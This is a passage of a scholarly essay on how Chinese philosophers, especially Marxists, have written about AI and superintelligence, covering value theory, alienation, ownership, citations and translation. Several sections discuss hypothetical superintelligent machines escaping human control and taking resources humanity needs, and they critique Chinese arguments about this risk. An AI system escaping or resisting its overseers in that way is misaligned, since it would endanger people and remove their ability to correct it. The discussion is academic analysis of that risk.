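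Yuan's account of the technology is also out of date. He wrote in 2021 that a program can do nothing outside the situations its algorithm provides for. Language models now handle requests that nobody foresaw, and AI agents often write a plan before acting, much as Marx's architect does. Yuan could reply that people still supply the plan's purpose, but people also supplied the purpose of Bostrom's sand-counting machine, and it could be dangerous anyway.

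### Marx's fragment on machines

Marx comes closest to discussing AI in a few pages of the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858 and never published. They describe a factory that runs almost without workers, which qualifies Zhao Tingyang's remark that Marx did not foresee high technology.

Marx argues that a hand tool works only as well as the person using it. In an automatic system of machinery, the skill has moved into the machine, which is "itself the virtuoso, with a soul of its own", and workers only watch over and regulate it. Because machines contain scientific knowledge, Marx calls them organs of the human brain, made by human hands. He calls a society's collective knowledge the "general intellect" and says it has become a direct force of production.

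Capitalism still measures wealth by labour time, even though wealth now depends mainly on science and less on how long people work. It reduces necessary labour to a minimum while relying on labour for its profits. Marx expected this contradiction to make production for exchange break down. People would then measure wealth by their free time.

Liu Haijun (2021), in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (AI's Civilizing Role and the Paradoxes of Its Development), applies this to AI. The machinery Marx knew had an engine, a transmission and a working tool. AI adds an intelligent control device, so the worker can give up even the watchman's job. Liu thinks this could free everyone from toil, but that under private ownership it would first make workers unemployed and then turn them into what Harari called a "useless class".

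The fragment supports Liu well on automation, but it does not help with superintelligence. Marx uses the machine's "soul" as a metaphor for the mechanical laws by which it runs, and he does not consider what would happen if the machine acted against its owner.

### Alienation old and new

In his manuscripts of 1844, Marx said that wage labour alienates workers in four ways. A woman who sews coats in a factory does not own them. She works only to earn a living, so the work is foreign to her. She loses the free, creative activity that Marx thought essential to human beings, and she comes to face other people as rivals or masters. The more she produces, the richer and more powerful her employer becomes. Marx insisted that the foreign power over her is another human being, not a god or nature.

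Sun Weiping, a philosopher at Shanghai University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Alienation of Human Beings* (2022; first published in Chinese in 2020) that AI has begun to turn into a new external force. He argues that it dominates people, openly or covertly, because the whole of society relies on it. Such a force can affect people who have never worked for wages, such as a pensioner who cannot book a doctor's appointment without a smartphone.

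The remedy depends on the kind of alienation. If the employer has the power, a change of ownership can remove it. But if the power comes from people's dependence on the technology, they might depend just as heavily on a publicly owned system.

Xiao (2021), in *从机器悖论到智能悖论* (From the Machine Paradox to the Intelligence Paradox), is closer to Marx. He argues that capital used machines to appropriate the forces of nature and now uses AI to appropriate science and data, which extends exploitation into people's minds and senses. *An Exploration into the Multiple Alienation of Human Beings in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further than Sun and warns that a self-aware superintelligence could worsen alienation. Like Zeng Yi, and unlike Marx, it recommends harmonious coexistence with machines.

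In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* (AI and the "New Confirmation" of Marx's Human Essence), Wang Shuixing (2022) rejects the idea of a new alienation. He thinks AI confirms human nature because it shows how much people can create. He dismisses the singularity and the end of humanity as "counterfactual", and says AI will instead end wage labour and the capitalist class.

This reply is weak. The atomic bomb also showed how much people can create, but that did not make it safe. Human extinction is counterfactual in the sense that it has not happened, but the same is true of the end of wage labour.

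### The automation of meaning

Hu Daping and Wang Xiaochun of Nanjing University extend the argument from work to culture. In *Automation of Social Production and Its Consequences* (2026), they divide the history of automation into three stages. In the factory, machines took over the production of goods. In the "technological society" of the mid-twentieth century, technology also shaped what people wanted, as the French sociologist Jacques Ellul and the German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse argued. In the present "cyber-society", AI automates the production of meaning, including the texts, images and judgements people use to make sense of their lives.

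Hu and Wang expect four consequences:

- **Life through interfaces.** Students who want leave need only a screenshot of a teacher's consent on WeChat. The teacher has a record of having taken responsibility and hardly needs to exercise any.
- **Society as an image.** People learn about society from online communities and games, which are full of their own wishes, and then expect real life to follow the same model.
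- **Mutual surveillance.** Cameras have long let a few people watch many. Phones also let many people watch one, so witnesses film an accident and feel no duty to help.
- **Transparent nihilism.** Machines turn out pictures and texts that nobody meant anything by, and people lose interest in whether they refer to anything real. Hu and Wang take this idea from the French theorist Jean Baudrillard.

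Most of their examples involve phones and social media, which were common before generative AI, and Baudrillard was making similar complaints in the early 1980s. The examples therefore offer little evidence that AI has started a new stage.

Wu Jing, a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University, argues that people's ideas might become more uniform if they relied for most of their knowledge on language models trained on other models' text. Wu (2023), in *通用人工智能會預設一種"公理化"的普遍性嗎?* (Does AGI Presuppose an "Axiomatic" Universality?), cites experiments in which such models lost rare cases first and their output became more uniform with each round of training. Later experiments found that developers can largely avoid this loss by keeping enough human text in the training data.

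Hu and Wang conclude that people must change the mode of production and imagine a modernity unlike the Western one before it is too late. But they also say that technology has overtaken capital as the main influence on industrial society. If so, changing who owns the technology might not make much difference, especially since their examples of WeChat and Taobao come from China, where the official ideology is already socialist.

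### Whether a machine can create value

Marx held that the value of a product is the labour time that society normally needs to make it, and that a machine only passes on the value it already has. A loom that costs 1,000 and weaves 10,000 metres of cloth before it wears out adds 0.1 to the value of each metre. A worker can add more than she costs, because she produces the value of her wages in part of the day and works the rest for her employer. Marx called this extra value surplus value and thought it was the source of all profit.

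Most Chinese Marxists who write about AI hold that only human labour creates value, so AI creates none. *Autonomous Labor or Automatic Production?* (2024) classes generative AI as a machine that produces useful things but no value. In *人工智能挑战背景下马克思劳动价值论时代化审思* (Rethinking Marx's Labour Theory of Value under the Challenge of AI), Yu Tianyu (2025) argues that AI can replace particular kinds of work, such as translating or welding, but that only human labour in general creates value. According to *A Critique of Misinterpretations of Marx's Labor Theory of Value* (2026), machines seem to create value only because capitalism disguises where value comes from.

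Wang Tian'en and Jiao Chenghuan (2025) argue in *The Value Creation of Artificial Intelligence* that artificial general intelligence can create value because it embodies creativity itself, whereas an ordinary machine embodies the results of human creativity. *Labor Theory of Value in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also holds that machines create value, but by means of the human labour stored in them.

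Whether a machine is a subject of labour may depend on its place in the economy rather than on whether it works creatively. An ox's ploughing can be worth far more than its feed, yet Marx would credit the new value to the farmer, because he saw value as a relation between people who exchange their labour. A clever machine that belongs to a company is in the same position as the ox, but one that owned itself, sold its services and paid for its own electricity would be much more like a worker. This view differs from Zhao's, which bases subjecthood on self-awareness.

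Wang Shuixing denies that machines create value partly for political reasons. In *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* (AI and Marx's Labour Theory of Value, 2021), he says that admitting AI could completely replace human labour would mean rejecting the labour theory of value, and with it the foundation of Marxism. This explains why the question matters so much to him, but it is not evidence about what AI can do.

The dispute is also older than Chinese worries about AI. In a July 2001 speech, Jiang Zemin, then leader of the Communist Party, called for deeper study of labour and value in a socialist society and opened the way for private business owners to join the Party. That November, Cheng Enfu's *科学地认识和发展劳动价值论* (Understanding and Developing the Labour Theory of Value Scientifically, 2001) argued that technology creates no value apart from living labour, but that a business owner's management work does. Wen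 Youhu's *论劳动价值一元论的科学性* (On the Scientific Character of the Single-Source Theory of Labour Value, 2001), in the same issue, rejected rival theories that credited capital, technology or knowledge. The later arguments about AI continue this debate and owe little to Bostrom.

### One hundred of capital

Suppose a firm has 100 of capital. It spends 80 on machines and materials, which Marx called constant capital, and 20 on wages. Its workers create as much surplus value as they receive in wages, so the surplus is 20. The rate of profit is the surplus divided by all the capital:

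20 ÷ (80 + 20) = 20%.

The firm then automates. It spends 95 on machines and materials and only 5 on wages, so the surplus falls to 5 and the rate of profit to 5%.

Now suppose the AI system itself creates value, and that it creates surplus value at the same rate as the workers. The 15 of the 95 that pays for running the system is then counted with the wages.

| Case | Machines and materials | Wages | Cost of running a value-creating AI | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
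|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20% |
| After automation, if only people create value | 95 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| After automation, if the AI also creates value | 80 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 20% |

Full automation would eventually destroy profit if only people create value, because a firm with no workers creates no surplus value. But if AI also creates value, profit can survive without human workers. Capitalists would then have no economic reason to keep employing people, and Marx's contradiction would not bring down capitalism.

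One firm's accounts cannot settle which view is right, because the first firm to automate can undercut its rivals and earn more for a while, and in Marx's theory competition also moves profit from industries with many workers to industries with few. The remaining workers might also produce more surplus. If 5 of wages yielded a surplus of 20, the rate of profit would be back at 20%. *人工智能时代"活劳动"减少与价值量增加矛盾吗?* (2024) (Can Value Grow While Living Labour Shrinks?) similarly argues that fewer workers may create more value for a time, because some kinds of labour create more than others. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more serious objection in 1961, when he proved that if real wages stay the same, a new technique that cuts costs at current prices cannot lower the general rate of profit.

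Zhao Min and Wang Jinqiu, in *资本主义智能化生产的马克思主义政治经济学分析* (A Marxist Political Economy of Intelligent Production under Capitalism), argue that intelligent production undermines the system of value on which capitalism depends. They expect this contradiction to slow AI down, because capitalists have to restrict it, whereas China's socialist economy will develop it fully. They welcome that prospect, but if superintelligence is dangerous, an economy without these restrictions might reach the danger sooner.

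### Common ownership and a machine nobody controls

Liu Haijun discusses superintelligence directly, summarizing Good, Bostrom, Hawking and the American futurist Ray Kurzweil. He replies that only beings with interests can have conflicts of interest. In his view, a robot has no interests, however clever it is, and so has no reason of its own to enslave anyone. He concludes that the apparent threat from machines is a threat from other people.

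Yet Liu also thinks that machines could escape control and destroy humanity. He writes that when capital uses AI for profit, the probability of losing control tends towards infinity, by which he clearly means that it becomes almost certain. His reason is that competing capitalists disregard the interests of workers, society and even their own class.

An invented example shows the strength of this argument. A company would earn 10 billion by releasing a system early, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would cost society 5,000 billion. The company can lose no more than it is worth, which is 100 billion. Its expected gain is

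10 − 1% × 100 = 9 billion,

so it releases the system. For society as a whole the result is

10 − 1% × 5,000 = −40 billion.

An owner who had to bear the whole loss from a catastrophe would wait, so common ownership could make one less likely, provided that the people in charge really answered to everyone who might suffer.

Common ownership would not help once a machine had escaped. Ownership is a right that people recognize among themselves, and it gives the owners no power over a machine that does not follow their orders. If the sand-counting machine belonged to all of humanity, it could still take the resources that humanity needs. It would not need interests of its own to do so, since two outcomes conflict whenever they cannot both happen. A flood has no interests either, but it can kill people no matter who owns the dam. The Banqiao dam in Henan belonged to a socialist state, and its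 collapse in a typhoon in 1975 killed tens of thousands of people.

Yuan admits that AI would carry some risk under socialism, for example if people used it to attack each other in private quarrels, and he considers such risks small and controllable. That is plausible for crime, but he assumes that people keep control of the machine, which is the point in dispute.

Liu also claims that without private ownership, states would have no fundamental conflicts of interest. If this were true, socialist countries would not race each other to superintelligence. But Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and China invaded Vietnam in 1979.

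His route to common ownership creates another problem. He expects AI to make goods so plentiful that private ownership loses its purpose. Outside the socialist countries, people would therefore have to develop very advanced AI under capitalism, the system in which he considers loss of control almost certain. Zhao's tianxia has a similar problem, since it probably needs advanced AI before it can make advanced AI safe.

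### Wang Xingfu on losing control

Wang Xingfu, who studies foreign Marxism at Fudan University, accepts the loss-of-control argument without making it depend on capitalism. In his 2023 essay on ChatGPT, he says that if a machine improves quickly and can do things people cannot, what matters is whether people have made something that can completely escape their control, and no longer whether it is conscious or a subject. His position is much closer to Bostrom's than to Zhao's or Yuan's.

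Wang Xingfu supports it with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the second of which requires robots to obey humans. He argues that even OpenAI's experts cannot explain how their models acquire new abilities, so they cannot guarantee obedience. This ignorance is a good reason not to rely on a machine's obedience, though it does not show that the machine will disobey.

Wang Xingfu takes his remedies from two Western thinkers. The German critic Walter Benjamin wrote that someone must cut the burning fuse before the spark reaches the dynamite, which Wang Xingfu reads as a warning that a disaster may leave no time for gradual correction. The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg wanted the people affected by a technology to help design it. Wang Xingfu thinks the choice between a final decision and this everyday politics depends on the situation, but he does not know how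 close the disaster is. Feenberg's method could catch problems that users notice early, but if a system might escape the first time it fails, only stopping in time would help.

He returned to the subject in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (Technological Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Age, 2025), where he measures progress in AI by how closely people and machines work together and how independently the machines act, without regard to who owns them.

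### How Chinese the argument is

The main argument is Marxist by the dependence test, because its conclusion that socialism makes AI safe does not follow without the premise that ownership determines how people use machines. Whether the argument is also Chinese is harder to say. Marxism began in Europe, but a tradition can become Chinese despite its foreign origin, as Buddhism did after arriving from India. Chinese philosophers have been working on Marxism since the first complete Chinese translation of the *Communist Manifesto* appeared in 1920. It seems fair to call Marxism a Chinese tradition where they have added something to it.

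Yuan uses one such addition, an account of practice as a process in which people put their abilities into things and the things in turn shape the people. The elements are Marx's, but Yuan takes the full account from Xiao Qian and Yang Geng, two Chinese philosophers who made practice the centre of Marxism. He needs it to argue that AI cannot engage in practice. Liu, by contrast, mostly quotes Marx directly, and a Marxist outside China could have made the same argument.

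Li Mi (2021), in *人工智能的民生伦理审视* (AI and the Ethics of People's Livelihood), presents the good that AI can do under Chinese socialism as a contribution of "Eastern wisdom". The phrase adds nothing to the argument, which depends on the economic system and would apply equally well to a socialist country in the West.

Wang Xingfu, Hu and Wang Xiaochun, and Wu rely much more on Western left-wing theory. Wu compares Marx's use of "general intellect" with that of the Italian philosopher Paolo Virno, and borrows her account of capitalism from the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. Ideas have also moved from China to the West. PESA Agora's *Fragment on the Machines*, written in the voice of a self-aware digital Marx, grew out of a talk on superintelligence at Peking University's School of Marxism.

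Western Marxists are divided about value in much the same way. Like Yu and Wang Shuixing, Wright holds in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff argue that artificial general intelligence might create value, in which case capitalism could continue without human workers. They draw a gloomier conclusion from this than Wang Tian'en and Jiao, who mainly want to develop Marx's theory.

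Chinese and Western Marxist arguments differ more in their political setting than in their theory. Wright says that capitalist society has to suppress the labour theory of value, whereas in China the theory is part of the state's official philosophy. Yuan can also assume that his country is already socialist and has therefore dealt with the main danger, which no Marxist in Britain or America could assume about their own. This premise is the most distinctively Chinese part of the argument and one of the weakest. Private companies build much of China's AI, and the delivery software that Zeng Yi complained about, which fined slow riders, is what Yuan would expect under capitalism.

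## What the texts cite and who asked the questions

Yuan Wei's sources are easy to trace because he quotes Marx by volume and page. Most authors are less explicit, and some quote a classic that their argument does not need. Counting references gives a rough idea of what they read, or at least of what they chose to cite.

### Four reference lists

Zeng, Zhao and colleagues set out the proposal for co-alignment in *Redefining Superalignment* (2025), which they later revised and renamed *Super Co-alignment*. The original version has 58 references. The table compares them with the references in three philosophical articles, by Han, by Yuan, and by Wang and Ma.

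Each work counts once, however often the author cites it. A work counts as Chinese if its first author was working in China and as Western otherwise, even if the citing author read it in Chinese translation. A work counts as being on AI risk if it is mainly about machines surpassing or endangering people, or about keeping machines under control. A classical text counts as classical even in a modern edition.

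| Text | Total | Western works on AI risk | Other Western works | Modern Chinese works | Classical Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 58 | about 43 | 5 | about 10 | 0 |
| Han | 18 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Yuan | 33 | 4 | 19 | 10 | 0 |
| Wang and Ma | 16 | 2 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| All four | 125 | about 54 | 45 | about 25 | 1 |

The figures for Zeng's team are approximate because reference lists do not give authors' institutions. Most of the 43 works on risk are technical papers about training and supervising AI systems, and only about a dozen discuss the dangers themselves.

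About four-fifths of the works the texts cite are Western. The three philosophical articles cite 67 works, but only 11 of these are from the Western literature on AI risk. Another 40 are Western works on other subjects, by authors such as Kant, Turing, Marx and Searle. The articles seem to owe more to a general education in Western philosophy than to Bostrom.

Four texts are a very small sample, and none is by Zhao Tingyang. One more essay with twenty classical references would raise the classical share from under 1% to about 14%. The result also depends on how the works are classified. Six of the Western works Yuan cites are volumes of Marx and Engels, and counting them as part of a Chinese tradition would make almost half of his list Chinese. He also cites a speech recognition system built by the Chinese company Baidu. It counts as Western because the first author was Dario Amodei, who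 worked at Baidu's laboratory in California and now heads Anthropic.

Counting citations also doesn't show how authors use their sources. Han's conclusion is his own, but the views he disagrees with come from Western authors. He mostly argues against two German philosophers, Hans Jonas and Jürgen Habermas, who were writing about genetic engineering. Jonas thought that people must not become the makers of people. Habermas thought that a child whose parents had selected it as an embryo could not see itself as fully in charge of its own life. Han replies to both that human nature has never been fixed. He uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy in a similar way. Yampolskiy holds that nobody can stop AI from improving, and Han says that if this is so, nobody can stop humans from evolving either.

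Zeng and colleagues cite mainly Western work when they describe the danger of superintelligence and the existing remedies. They take their account of how morality grew out of mammals' care for their young from the philosopher Patricia Churchland. But when they discuss a society shared by humans and superintelligence, they cite only Zeng's own list of principles, seven times.

They also borrow definitions in order to criticize them, taking "superintelligence" from Bostrom and "superalignment" from OpenAI. OpenAI asked how people could make AI systems much smarter than themselves follow human intentions. Zeng's team calls this definition "somewhat limited" and replaces it with one in which humans must change too.

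### How Wang Yangming entered the co-alignment paper

*Super Co-alignment* lists 57 references, and the only classical Chinese one is by Wang Yangming. He appears in the paragraph that also draws on Bostrom and Descartes.

Near the end of his life, Wang summed up his teaching about good and evil in four sentences. The mind in itself is neither good nor evil. Good and evil appear when intentions begin to move. People tell them apart by an innate moral knowledge (良知). They act on this knowledge by doing good and removing evil. In 1527, while Wang was still alive, two of his students were already arguing about what he meant.

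The teaching suits Zeng's plan fairly well. An untrained machine has no good or evil intentions, but it may acquire both, so it needs to tell them apart and act accordingly. Wang also thought that a person who follows rules without this inner knowledge is not truly good, which resembles Zeng's complaint about imposing values on a machine from outside.

By the dependence test, however, the Wang Yangming passage is ornamental, because Zeng and colleagues had already made the same proposal without it. Wang is not among the 58 references in the earlier version, where they go straight from Bostrom's gorillas to the evolution of morality in mammals. They already want a machine with a sense of self and empathy that can distinguish good from evil.

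Wang may still have influenced Zeng, who could have been thinking about him for years before citing him. But the published argument does not rely on Wang. Descartes is missing from the earlier list too, so the authors probably weren't just trying to make the paper look more Chinese.

If they did rely on Wang, they would face a problem, because he thought that everyone has moral knowledge from the start and needs only to clear away the selfish desires that obscure it. A machine has no such knowledge to uncover unless its makers put it there or it learns it from people. Zeng's plan to build moral intuition in stages is much closer to Churchland's view than to Wang's.

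Another small clue is that Zeng and colleagues use the biblical form of the golden rule when they say they want machines to "do unto others as you would have them do unto you". The best-known form in the *Analects* is negative: do not do to others what you do not want yourself (己所不欲，勿施于人).

The difference could matter for an AI. If it would be glad to have its memory edited to make it more efficient, the biblical rule would require it to do the same to people, whereas the negative rule would allow it to leave them alone. The negative rule is somewhat safer, because an AI can always obey it by doing nothing. Zeng's team did not use this Confucian premise, although it could have made a difference here.

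But the wording is weak evidence of where the idea came from. The biblical form is a stock phrase in English, so a Chinese author writing in English might use it without thinking of the Bible. The *Analects* also contains a positive version, in which a good person who wants to stand helps others to stand.

### Translated books and the first Chinese essays

Publication dates show which books Chinese authors could have read in their own language before writing about superintelligence.

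| Year | Western book published in Chinese | Chinese writing on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | |
| 2015 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | Huang Tiejun on the superbrain; Wang Xiaoyang on whether AI can surpass human intelligence |
| 2016 | | Zhai and Peng on strong AI |
| 2017 | Harari, *Homo Deus* (2015) | The debate in Shanghai |
| 2018 | Tegmark, *Life 3.0* (2017) | Zhao Tingyang on near and distant worries; He Huaihong on the singularity |
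| 2019 | | Zhao on self-awareness; Han on humanism |
| 2020 | Russell, *Human Compatible* (2019) | |

Kurzweil's book came out in Chinese four years before Huang's article. Bostrom's came out in Chinese the same year as the article, so Huang may not have read it. Russell's came out too late to affect any of the essays in the table. CITIC Press published the Chinese editions of the books by Bostrom, Harari and Russell, so a few editors had considerable influence over which Western arguments ordinary Chinese readers met.

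Scholars could use Western works before they were translated into Chinese. Han cites Bostrom and Tegmark in English, although a Chinese edition of Tegmark existed by then. Wang and Ma also cite Bostrom in English, while Yuan quotes Kurzweil and Harari from Chinese editions.

Huang predicted that machines would reach general human ability in about 2045. Wang and Ma note that Kurzweil had predicted the singularity for that year. Huang may have taken the date from Kurzweil, who also extrapolated from exponential trends. But Kurzweil expected machines to reach the human level much earlier, in 2029, and surveys of AI researchers at the time gave dates close to Huang's.

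Chinese philosophers had also been discussing AI as a human product long before any of these translations. Yuan cites a 1978 article by Chen Bu, published two years after Mao's death, which describes AI as turning the human ability to know things into something people can study and simulate. Chen's description, which Yuan still finds useful, does not address superintelligence.

The clearest borrowed phrase is in the title of a 2018 essay by He Huaihong, an ethicist at Peking University. The essay is called "The Singularity Is Near: Good News or Bad?" (奇点临近：福音还是噩耗), and the first four characters are the Chinese title of Kurzweil's book. He Huaihong used the phrase to question Kurzweil's optimism, because he feared that the singularity might be the greatest challenge AI brings.

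He Huaihong's remedy draws less on Kurzweil. In another 2018 essay he proposed limiting what machines can do, above all their use of violence, before trying to give them good values. He also wanted to keep them small and specialized. Bostrom had also distinguished limiting a machine's abilities from shaping its motives. But since the 1990s He Huaihong had defended a "bottom-line ethics" (底线伦理), which holds that people who disagree about the good life can still agree on a few prohibitions. A ban on violent machines follows naturally from that, so he could have reached it without Bostrom. The ban would not cover every dangerous machine, since Bostrom's sand counter need not be violent. General-purpose language models have also made it much harder to keep machines specialized.

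Wang and Ma borrow more directly, adopting Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence and citing the pages. A fast superintelligence thinks as people do but more quickly, a collective one combines many smaller minds, and a qualitative one is cleverer than any human mind. They hardly use these distinctions later, except to call swarms of machines a collective superintelligence. Their argument that AI could be conscious relies on Hilary Putnam, Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, American philosophers who were writing about the mind rather than the dangers of AI.

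### Questions from an American foundation

Some Chinese philosophers wrote about AI because someone asked them to. The Berggruen Institute put its own questions to the philosophers who wrote *Intelligence and Wisdom*, and Zhao titled his contribution as a reply to those questions. The institute had invited the philosophers to explain what Chinese thought could contribute, and a specialist in Confucianism who accepts such an invitation will probably write about Confucius. So the book alone doesn't show that Chinese philosophers naturally turn to the classics when they think about AI.

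At least seven of the nine essays start from a Chinese tradition. The three philosophical articles in the table above, which the institute did not commission, cite one classical text among 67 references. These figures measure different things, but they suggest that classical philosophy enters the debate much more often when an editor asks for it. There are exceptions, such as Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, who based their account of AI on Cook Ding without writing for the institute.

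The institute may also have influenced the debate outside its own book. In April 2018, a few months after the institute's first meetings of philosophers and AI scientists, the journal *Philosophical Trends* (哲学动态) printed Zhao's essay on near and distant worries (pp. 5–12) and Zhang Xianglong's essay on deep learning and the mind (pp. 13–22). Both men later contributed to *Intelligence and Wisdom*. The meetings may have prompted both essays, but AlphaGo's victories had already given a philosophy journal enough reason to discuss AI.

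A philosopher can give a Chinese answer to a question from abroad. If a hospital asked a Confucian about surrogate motherhood, the question would come from modern medicine, but an answer based on what children owe their parents would still be Confucian. The institute's questions explain why Gan wrote about conscious robots, but not why he wanted them to be capable of family affection.

Chinese funders also shape the debate. A state grant for research on historical materialism and Marx's critique of political economy supported Yuan's article, and unsurprisingly he found the answer in the mode of production. He also organized the special section in which the article appeared. Wang and Ma had state grants to study how people know other minds and how artificial cognition challenges natural cognition. Their article accordingly spends more space on whether a machine could have a mind than on how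 to control one. None of these grants required a particular conclusion, but they made some questions easier to pursue.

### "The Bostrom of China" and other translations

English readers know the Chinese debate mostly through the texts translators choose. Jeffrey Ding introduced Zhao to them as "the Bostrom of China", with a question mark. The label helped readers who had never heard of Zhao see why they might care about him. It also suggested that he was a Chinese version of Bostrom, although the two disagree about whether a machine must be self-aware to be dangerous.

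Translators who are worried about superintelligence will probably choose authors who share their worry. They are more likely to translate an essay warning that AI could end human history than one on whether robots create surplus value, though Chinese Marxists have written a great deal about the latter. Foreign readers may then overestimate how alarmed Chinese philosophers are. The Berggruen volume could lead them to underestimate it, since Song introduces Chinese thought as a source of calm.

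The English abstract of Han's article leaves out his warning about superintelligence and mistranslates the reason for his optimism. Han is optimistic because, he writes, human evolution already shows a trend towards the unity of the cultural and the physical. The translator misread the word for "already" (业经), so the abstract refers to a trend "in today's economy". An English reader could easily think that Han is hopeful for economic reasons.

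Translation into Chinese can also affect the philosophy. The usual Chinese word for an AI "agent" is 代理, which means a representative who acts for someone else. Han thinks this is inaccurate because an agent in the relevant sense acts on its own account, so he coins the term 自为者, "one that acts for itself". He also objects to 通用人工智能, the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", because 通用 means "for general use" and makes the machine sound like a passive tool. He prefers 一般, which means "general" and is compatible with the machine being the equal of a human.

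These translation choices bear on the dispute about whether superintelligence would be a tool or a subject. Someone who has always called an AI agent a "representative" may find it strange to suggest that it could have its own aims, while Han's term makes this true by definition. But neither translation is evidence about how a machine would behave.

### Reading that leaves no reference

Authors do not cite everything that influences them. Wang and Ma warn that a superintelligence might enslave humanity and use people as a source of nutrients, as in *The Matrix*. They name the film but do not include it in their references, and they cite no research for the scenario. The film is a poor guide to the danger, since a human body yields less energy than it consumes as food. Films have probably shaped many other accounts of superintelligence in both countries. Yang suggests that people have seen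 so many gloomy films that they have grown numb to the warnings.

Counting references also understates how much Chinese texts draw on the classics, because Chinese authors often use classical phrases without citing them, much as an English author might write "to be or not to be" without citing *Hamlet*. For example, Han says that a strong AI would demote humans from being "the most intelligent of all things" (万物之灵). The phrase goes back to the *Book of Documents*, a Confucian classic that he does not cite.

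Han's thought experiment about early humans who refuse to cook or build houses may also have an uncited source. Just before the thought experiment, he mentions the legendary rulers who led the ancient Chinese from raw food to cooked food and from caves to houses. In the third century BC, the philosopher Han Fei used similar legends to argue against people who wanted to revive ancient ways. He wrote that one sage had taught people to live in wooden nests and another to make fire, but that people in a later dynasty would have laughed at anyone who offered them these inventions. Han Fei concluded that methods must change with the times.

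Both authors use early inventions to criticize people who would stop change, so Han may have had this passage in mind. If he did, a Chinese source inspired his argument, though his footnotes don't mention it. The argument would still count as Western under the dependence test, because it works equally well with early inventions from anywhere. The test identifies only the premises an argument needs, and an author can get an idea from a book without relying on any of its premises.

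Yang asks how imagining a superintelligence differs from imagining a golden mountain, a standard example in European philosophy, or the Monkey King, the hero of a sixteenth-century Chinese novel. He answers that superintelligence is the product of three kinds of imagination, from science fiction, technology and the media. Replacing the Monkey King with Sherlock Holmes would not change his point.

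References are also a poor guide to ideas that an author reached independently. Wang and Ma agree with Bostrom that superintelligence is possible, but they argue that artificial general intelligence is not. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A machine would have general intelligence only if it matched human intelligence.
2. To judge whether it did, people would need to be able to tell human and machine intelligence apart.
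3. The boundary of the human is vague, so at the human level nobody could do this.
4. The goal of matching human intelligence therefore has no clear meaning, and nobody can achieve it.

Wang and Ma support the third step with a story. A virus threatens to kill all humans but does not harm dogs, so surgeons save people by moving their brains into dogs' bodies. Afterwards, the usual ways of telling people from dogs no longer work. Wang and Ma think superintelligence avoids this difficulty because it would be far beyond the boundary, just as anyone can recognize a completely bald man without knowing how few hairs make someone bald.

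The argument fails because a vague boundary can still be crossed. Men go bald gradually, although no single hair marks the change, and a machine could pass through the human level on its way to superintelligence in the same way. Wang and Ma did not borrow this argument from Bostrom, who does not make it. It is Wang's own, and Wang had already published it in 2015. Although its author is Chinese, it uses no premise from Chinese philosophy and rests on a puzzle about vagueness that Greek philosophers were discussing in the fourth century BC.
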